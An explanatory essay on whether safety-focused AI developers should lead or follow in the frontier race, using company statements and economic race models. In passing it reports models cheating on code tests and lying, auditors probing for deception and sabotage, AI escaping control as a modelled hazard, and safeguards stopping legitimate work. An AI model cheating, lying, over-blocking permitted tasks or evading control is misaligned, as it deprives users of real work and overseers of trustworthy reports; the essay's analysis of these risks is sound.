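# Whether safety-minded AI developers should lead or follow in the AI race

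## The question and its background

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several people who run or work at them think these systems could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Some of them conclude that, among developers (companies or other bodies that train their own large AI models), the careful ones should lead. Critics reply that every company founded on that reasoning has sped up the race. The dispute is over whether a safety-minded developer should lead, follow, or stay out of the race.

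Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this influence the race to the top, in which rivals copy a company's safety practices to win staff, customers and reputation. He adds in a footnote that a company can also influence others from behind, but less powerfully.

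That footnote narrows the question. If a developer in second place keeps some of its influence, leading is justified only if the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra speed it adds to everyone's development. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record holds up well on this comparison, and says that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He is Anthropic's chief executive, and he published this assessment five weeks after the company filed to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he warns about, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. For this argument, a careful developer is one that would accept more delay or cost for safety than its rivals would at the same capability. Whether Anthropic or any other developer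 fits that description is part of the dispute.

### The frontier and what safety costs there

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. In late 2026 five American companies train models at or near it: OpenAI, whose flagship is GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic; Google, with its Gemini models; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Chinese developers are behind them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page otherwise hostile to Amodei, he estimates that a few months at most usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

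The autumn of 2026 fits his description. OpenAI released Astra in September amid talk of a "generational leap". After Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, the newsletter writer thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best offering, at least for the moment. On 18 November Google released the last of four Gemini 4 models in about a month and said that model ranked first on an index of coding agents. A product launch, a commentator's opinion and a single index are not enough to rank the developers, but they suggest that nobody holds first place for long.

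With leads this short, a developer gives up a lot by being cautious. It has to test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and add safeguards, which takes staff, chips and weeks that could go into the next model. The speed, money or computing power that a developer gives up this way is its safety cost.

Safety precautions can slow a developer's research. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it to help develop later models, though it may use the model for safety work immediately, and Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so two weeks without the newest model probably means two weeks of slower research. A 90-day wait would erase a three-month lead if the nearest rival did not wait too.

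CNA reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, about $110 billion to Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion to Google for computing power, and that it must make many of these payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. Two of these suppliers, Google and SpaceX, own rival developers. Commitments of this size give a developer a strong reason to use its computing power for products that sell.

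Safeguards can also annoy customers, and a developer earns nothing from a model it withholds. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop users' tasks. At about the same time, Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Fewer interventions don't necessarily make a model less safe, since a better filter raises fewer false alarms. But customers whose work keeps being interrupted can switch to a competitor, and both companies were preparing to go public.

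Some safety work earns back its cost, because a model that reliably does what people ask is a better product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. The problem is safety work that attracts no customers or drives them away.

### How the same reasoning founded two companies

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known AI research company, the year before. The email became public through a later lawsuit between the two men.

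Seven months later they launched OpenAI, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015) did not mention Google. The founders wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and that they hoped to grow OpenAI into one. OpenAI was a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and it encouraged its researchers to publish.

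OpenAI's founders were blunter about rivals in their private correspondence. OpenAI (2024) published some of it during its legal fight with Musk, so the selection serves OpenAI's side, though the messages were written at the time of the events. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, listed what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The first item on the list was to have the best AI results each year, and the last was "an overwhelming hardware advantage". That September he and Greg Brockman, another founder, reminded Musk that he had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared that worry.

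Brockman also saw the danger in racing. Musk had written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In January 2018, Brockman replied that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that it should keep other actors honest "via leading by example". Leading by example in this way is close to what Amodei later called the race to the top.

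Amodei was then at OpenAI, where he went on to co-lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He and a group of colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, he explains why with reasoning that resembles Altman's email but is less fatalistic. He argues that many actors can build powerful AI, so much depends on how they build it, and that a company that built it carefully, published its safety methods and argued for regulation could lower the risk from everyone's models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts a version of this into legal form: the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. CNA reports that the dominant belief among Anthropic's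 researchers is that AI needs "a safe pair of hands".

Musk started xAI in March 2023, so people who were at OpenAI in its first years have now launched three of the five American frontier developers, counting OpenAI itself. A critic will say that founding OpenAI led to more competitors, and a defender will answer that each founder faced a race that was already under way and included Google. The letters are good evidence of the founders' intentions and fears. They support the claim that worry about Google was one of several motives, but they don't show how fast Google would have moved without these competitors.

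### Four positions

Amodei is the obvious proponent of the view that a careful developer should lead and set the standard. He thinks a leading developer's example carries more weight, and he denies that leading means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The closest thing to a case for staying just behind the leader is thezvi's December 2026 reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws others into both races. He does not think this is a good trade-off, because a company can race to the top from second or joint first place. He offers this as an objection to Anthropic's strategy and does not develop it into a plan for a company that follows.

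Jacob Coxon drew a more drastic conclusion, that safety-minded developers should not build advanced AI. In September 2026 he left his research job at Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between it and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), posted in his support. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His figure is not an outlier. Fortune (2026) compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically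 about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but was still running a research team at Anthropic, so they seem to differ less over how dangerous AI is than over what difference it makes whether one person or company takes part.

The remaining position is to slow every developer at once with a common rule. In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting the growth of capability to a rate that safety work can match. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly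 reduce the risk.

Amodei therefore holds two of the four positions, since he wants to lead now and asks for a rule. His company seems willing to slow down only to a limited extent without the rule. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to build AI. Others reject the rule. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that rules aimed only at frontier developers would let incumbents write them and shut out newcomers.

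### Equilibrium, externality and counterfactual

All of these arguments draw on a few ideas from economics and philosophy. One is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, when the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind have to stand to see. Everyone would see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat, but anyone who sits down alone loses their view. An usher can fix this by making everyone sit. The case for a common rule is that AI developers are in the same situation. Whether they are is less certain, because a developer that fears disaster enough, or gains enough from a reputation for safety, might be cautious even if its rivals are not.

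An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it, for which the decider is neither charged nor paid. A household with a wood stove gets the heat, but much of the smoke drifts to its neighbors, so it burns more wood than it would if the smoke stayed indoors. Similarly, most victims of an AI catastrophe would own no part of the company that caused it. Hurrying rival developers is also an externality. Some externalities are good, such as when a developer publishes a safety method that others use for free. The tension Amodei describes is between a good externality of leading and a bad one.

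The question also involves the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. If a bakery would have hired the next applicant anyway, the person who takes the job has not added a baker to the town. Altman's remark that AI was going to happen anyway is a counterfactual claim, and so is Amodei's that Anthropic could reduce the risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". No one can observe the world without Anthropic, so much of the evidence has to come from formal models, experiments and comparisons with other industries.

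### The causal claims in dispute

A person can grant that leading speeds up the field and still favour it, provided that the influence is large and the likely replacement worse. The answer depends on how strong each of several effects is:

1. Competition lowers safety. A developer with a close rival takes less care than it would alone. If this were false, there would be little reason to mind a race.
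2. One more developer makes the race more dangerous, and one developer's restraint makes it less so. Critics of the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this. Those who say that AI will arrive on the same date regardless deny it.
3. A leader can afford to spend its lead on safety. This depends on how long the lead is and how long the safety work takes, and also on whether it is leaders or laggards (developers that are behind) who take the bigger risks.
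4. First place gives a careful developer influence that second place does not, over rivals' practices, over where researchers choose to work, and over governments.
5. A careful developer at the front speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes the direction of this effect; its size is open.
6. If a careful developer stepped back, a less careful one would lead instead. The case for leading is much weaker if the next in line is about as careful, or a good deal slower.
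7. Leading developers can help to bring about a limit on everyone. Altman and Amodei both need this to be true, since each runs a company that goes on building while he asks for the limit.

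## How competition lowers safety: a basic model

Competition can lower safety even when every team fears a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple algebraic model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Researchers who model AI races still extend this model or compare their results with it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

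Each team has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions. It picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s; otherwise, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone, including the teams that lost.

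A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from lost profits or from something worse. The "AGI dictatorship" that OpenAI's founders feared would be a rival's victory with a high e.

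Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Because complete safety always lowers a team's score by one unit, µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the gaps between teams are usually bigger than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

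### The runner-up sets the limit

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − D. A victory of that kind is worth just under s − D to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. So it overtakes whenever

s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

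The leader can therefore keep first place only if its safety is no higher than D/e, and since safety can't exceed 1, it chooses the smaller of 1 and D/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, start from a more general model in which luck helps decide the winner, and they get the same rule when they shrink the role of luck to nothing.

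For example, if D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the rule gives s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up then gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose s = 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would get from the leader's victory. If e rises to 1, the leader can't go above s = 0.2 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

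It may help to think in months. If complete safety took fifteen months of work, a leader that was three months ahead would have D = 0.2. At maximum enmity it can spend three months on safety, exactly its lead. At e = 0.5 it can spend six, because the runner-up would have to finish with less than three months of safety work to win, and it doesn't want to win that way. (Nobody knows how long complete safety would really take.)

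Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity for every team, but the e in D/e is the runner-up's. The leader's own values don't appear in the rule, so any leader, careful or not, takes as much care as it can without losing. A careful developer that wants to be safer than D/e has to give up first place. Putting a careful developer in front therefore makes less difference than one might hope if the developer behind it is close and hates to lose.

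In the example with e = 0.5, both teams would do better if they could bind themselves to complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the runner-up would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But neither team can bring this about alone, just like the concertgoers who would all rather sit. This is why the model appeals to people who want a common rule.

Without a rule, the teams could still reduce their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend doing so by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Bova and colleagues examine a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose each team in the example pledges half its winnings to causes it values 60% as much as keeping the money. Losing is then less bad compared with winning, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64.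 This works only if the teams believe the winner will pay.

### More teams and more information

The average lead shrinks as more teams join. If the capabilities of n teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n + 1 intervals with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of these intervals, so the expected lead is also 1/(n + 1). At maximum enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the expected risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five.

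Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these risks:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
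| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Safety is highest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that cuts corners might be endangering a victory it would have won anyway. In the first row, two ignorant teams each choose s = 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%, but its chance of winning safely falls from 25% to about 24%. A runner-up that knows it is behind would lose anyway, so it risks nothing by cutting corners, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead.

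When teams know only their own capability, stronger teams take more care. With two teams at maximum enmity, a team with capability c = 0.8 chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and a team with c = 0.2 chooses s = 0.1. Weak teams are reckless but seldom win, so most of the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. More teams usually mean more danger, but when µ is high, an extra team can lower the risk by making it less likely that every team is weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

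The results about information need more caution than the rest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers in 2026 can compare their released models, though *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points to a gap between those and their internal models, which are often secret. Secrecy can also make people race against a rival who isn't close. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep adjusting their speed.

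The 67% and 83% figures assume that a developer considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. That is hard to believe of a developer that thinks disaster means human extinction, so the figures shouldn't be read as forecasts. With µ still at 1 but e at 0.1, the risk when everyone knows everyone's capability drops to about 10% for two teams and 22% for five. Those levels are still alarming if the disaster is extinction, and going from two teams to five still more than doubles the risk. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in a journal, they added that its lessons hold only if the results persist in more realistic models.

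### One winner, one decision

One unrealistic assumption of the basic model is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds. As luck matters more, a small advantage is less likely to decide the outcome, so teams gain less by cutting corners, and most races in their model become safer. When luck decides almost everything, no team takes any risk. The basic model therefore probably overstates the danger for technologies whose development is unpredictable.

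The basic model also understates the danger by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, a trailing team's model can do harm while the race is still going on. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. If they matter as much as the winner's, and if the teams are at maximum enmity and don't know their capabilities, each team chooses half as much safety as before (unless it was already at the ceiling). Each team takes fewer precautions because they protect it less when the other team can still cause a disaster.

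The race may also never end. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) when all three were at OpenAI, raises the possibility of a perpetual race in which developers keep competing to stay ahead. It also questions whether being first is worth so much, since a follower can copy the leader's research, learn from how its customers behave and wait until the regulations are clearer. In the autumn of 2026, no developer seemed able to hold first place for long, which looks more like a perpetual race than a race for a single prize. Enmity should be lower in a perpetual race, because losing the lead for a few weeks is much less bad than losing it for good.

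But Askell and colleagues note that a perpetual race still rewards speed when the gap between companies is small. They add that if AI progress became extremely fast, the gaps would probably widen, and a company that was far ahead could undermine the others. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research will therefore find a race for a single prize more realistic than someone who expects steady progress will.

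Finally, the teams in the model decide only once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which makes cooperation easier, because a developer can earn trust early on and retaliate if a rival breaks it. Very rapid progress would leave little time to build that trust, and so would bring developers closer to the single decision in the model. According to Askell and colleagues, whether a developer holds back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same, and on what each combination of choices would bring it. Suppose that caution by both is worth 8 to each developer, racing by both is worth 4, racing against a cautious rival is worth 10, and being cautious while the rival races is worth 0. Then racing is better whatever the rival does. Now suppose that customers leave a careless developer whenever a careful one is available, so that racing against a cautious rival is worth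 only 5. Caution is then the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to be cautious.

### When customers and courts reward caution

Customers changed the outcome in that example, but the basic model has no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize companies for unsafe products, and so keep minimum safety at a level most people accept.

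Customers reward safety if they can tell which products are safe and care about the difference. A company that expects to deal with them for years also has a reputation to protect. For AI, Askell and colleagues find each of these incentives weaker. A buyer can't inspect a large neural network for dangerous behaviour, and often the developer can't either. Waiting to see which systems fail doesn't help if the failure is irreversible. Liability also deters less when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Bankruptcy limits the company's losses, so it has little financial reason to care whether the damage is ten or a thousand times what it can pay.

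Much of the harm would also be an externality, meaning it would fall on people who neither make nor buy the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian injured by a car with faulty brakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Competition can still increase some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several companies, which build competing products on it. Competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it isn't paid for all the benefit that its safety work brings to those companies and their customers. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, though they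 also sell their own products. The paper considers harms such as misinformation and malicious use, and its results probably don't apply to extinction, because customers can't avoid that risk by choosing a safer product.

As a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. They warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Employees and managers who don't want to hurt anyone will usually push for more safety, whatever the market pays for it.

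### Safety as part of the product

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) most directly challenges the model's assumption that safety only slows a team down. It argues that the pressure to release new models has also given developers a strong incentive to make better alignment tools. Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI auditor that tests another model in long, realistic scenarios designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment on this measure fell sharply over 2025 while the models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, but he describes xAI as an exception.

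Market pressure probably helped reduce cheating and lying by AI models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, one of Anthropic's alignment leads, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. A programmer who pays for working code will notice when the model has merely fooled the tests, so fixing this is safety work that earns back its cost. Askell and colleagues' argument already allowed for some of this, since it requires only that safety work add less to speed than the other things a developer could spend the money on.

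If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, the most safety a leader can maintain doubles from D/e to 2D/e (up to the ceiling of 1). With D = 0.2 and e = 1, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the same effect as doubling the lead. If safety didn't lower the score at all, every team would choose s = 1 and the race would do no harm. Rinehart's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition lowers every kind of safety.

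It is weaker evidence about the kinds that matter most here. Petri can score only the misbehaviour it provokes, and a developer that uses the score as a target may fix what the auditor finds and leave the rest. Customers exert the least pressure where failures are rare or hidden from them. Developers will do profitable safety work whether or not they are racing, but the basic model still applies to the rest. How much that is probably depends on how capable the AI models are. Rinehart concedes that the trend may not continue at much higher capability, and Leike, who is optimistic about alignment, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that a problem being solvable "doesn't mean it's solved".

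Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, and that each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, anyone who stops because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge needed to manage that danger. Most of the AI failures that developers have fixed so far fit this description, since people survived and learned from them. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster ends the game, so no one can correct the mistake.

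## What an added developer or one developer's restraint does to the race

In the basic race model, an extra team adds danger mainly by shrinking the leader's expected lead. Critics of the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic usually make a broader claim, that each new developer makes all the others hurry. If they are right, a developer that holds back might also let the others slow down. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies both possible effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The inputs are assumptions, several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

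### Computing power, safety knowledge and a prize

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. It chooses how much to use for research that makes its AI more capable, and the rest goes to serving customers.

At full speed, a developer puts half its computing power into capability research and finishes in 18 months. Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months. A developer that halves its research share to 25% finishes only about four months later, because it has more computing power when it reaches each later stage.

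The danger in the model is that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend and escapes their control. Part of the hazard grows with every month that a capable AI system is in use, and part comes with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay gives researchers time to learn, but it also means more months of using AI that is already dangerous. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only add danger, and no developer in the model would slow down.

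The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any developer destroys everything for all of them. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

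### The hurdle for a month of delay

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, so that V = 1% means that H falls by 0.01. When N identical developers race, Gan shows that each accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much a head start helps a developer win the prize, with each month multiplying its odds against a rival by e^κ. The prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain is π = Π/(Π + NB).

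The baseline has three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and a prize worth three times B, which makes π = 0.5. If one developer delays by a month, discounting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of the prize also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers the payoff by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%. But only a third of the industry's hazard comes from its own research, so its delay lowers that hazard by V/3. The delay is worthwhile if V/3 is at least 2.75%, or V is at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

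This hurdle is the sum of 0.25% from discounting, 7.5% from the contest, and 0.50% from the hazard externality. The externality arises because a developer counts only its own losses from the danger it adds, although a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too.

Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together and none falls behind, so the hurdle is just r, or 0.25%. The best common rule for the developers cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. This rule is the one that maximises their joint profits, with everyone else's losses left out, so even selfish developers would nearly stop capability research if each could be sure the others would too. Most of the benefit depends on their willingness to accept a long delay, though. If the rule can delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk falls only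 to 47%.

Gan gets the 7.5% for the contest by assuming that racing developers put half their computing power into research and solving for the κ that would make them do so, not by measuring it. The result does show that discounting and the externality can't by themselves explain such a fast race if it carries a 75% risk. But if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, developers in the model would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize.

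Removing the contest from the baseline lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. Gan also keeps the contest but makes each developer count the losses its research causes all three, which lowers the risk to 33%. That case resembles a race between three careful developers. Their care removes more than half the risk, but they still compete for the prize, and the risk remains more than five times as high as under a common rule.

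### One more developer

The hurdle rises with the number of developers. A newcomer is one more rival to win the prize from, and each developer now accounts for a smaller fraction of the hazard and so counts less of it. With the prize still worth three times B, the baseline gives:

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
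| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

On these figures, a third developer makes the race much more dangerous, but a fifth adds no further danger because four developers already spend everything on research except the 5% for safety. If the five American frontier developers behaved like the ones in this table, one of them leaving would not make anyone safer.

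This conclusion depends on how Gan counts the hazard. The table divides a fixed industry hazard among the developers, so a newcomer adds danger only by making everyone race harder. If each developer instead brings its own fixed hazard, the formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two developers, 8.25% for three, about 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth developer then makes the others slightly more patient, but its own models add danger. If all four kept their research at 50%, the risk would rise from 75% to about 84%, and their slightly greater patience would offset only a little of that increase. Gan reports that total risk rises with each additional developer up to five in this version too. A departure would also lower the risk. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would come from one company's mistake should probably prefer this version to the table.

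*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about markets with many developers. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. The firms draw on a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model a new developer brings its own computing power. When the pool is divided among more firms, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

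They also find a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm. Firms keep racing even then. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, explains in a 2026 article from the school that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Altman made much the same argument in a 2015 email to Musk. In the model, this reasoning can be correct for each firm and still leave all of them worse off than if none had raced.

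*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this argument with a model in which the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff. It therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and making it larger deters nobody. In Gan's model the danger doesn't cancel, because a developer that slows down removes some of it. The argument that "it will happen anyway" is therefore strongest for a developer whose own research adds little danger, and it would be odd for a company at the frontier to claim that about its research.

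The critical market size also matters for policies that restrict chips. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only below the critical size, where firms can devote resources to safety as well as speed, and more dangerous above it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

### A cautious entrant

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that adding a cautious public developer can improve welfare "in some environments", an exception to the rule that more developers mean more danger. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety before speed could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

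An added project helps only if it does enough good to outweigh the effect of crowding the market. It could do so by having a real chance of reaching AGI first, or by giving its rivals a reason to slow down. A project so slow that nobody worries about it would do neither.

Gan doesn't examine a cautious entrant, but the model's formulas allow a rough calculation. If a fourth developer joins the baseline race and holds its capability research to 10%, it finishes about ten months after the others. If each developer has its own fixed hazard, the original three barely change their speed and the risk rises from 75% to about 80%. If the four share a fixed industry hazard instead, the original three race harder and the risk is about 76%. The careful entrant doesn't help in either case because a catastrophe can start at any developer in this model, not just at the winner as in the basic race model.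 Anyone who expects the first safe superintelligence to protect the world from the others has much more reason to welcome a careful entrant.

The result is harder still to apply to a private company. A government can fund a public project and tell it to put safety first, whereas a company has to attract customers and investors, many of whom want it to win. Anthropic also has enormous computing bills to pay. It might stay careful anyway, but it would face pressure that a public project could avoid.

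A developer's commitment to caution may matter more than who owns it. The Harris School of Public Policy also describes a version of the result in which a private company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, and its competitors slow down in response. For this to work, rivals have to believe that the company will keep its promise when it starts to lose customers. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's offer to slow down if the whole industry does gives rivals no reason to go first, so it doesn't make Anthropic the cautious entrant in the model.

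### When one developer slows down

If one of Gan's three developers nearly drops out, cutting its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one developer achieves a similar share of the reduction from a common limit. If the developer cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if the same limit applied to all three.

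Most of the benefit in the near-dropout case comes from removing almost all of the developer's own contribution to the hazard. That would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals carried on as before. Their slowing down lowers it by another four percentage points. In the model, no newcomer takes the developer's place, and its staff and investors don't move to its rivals.

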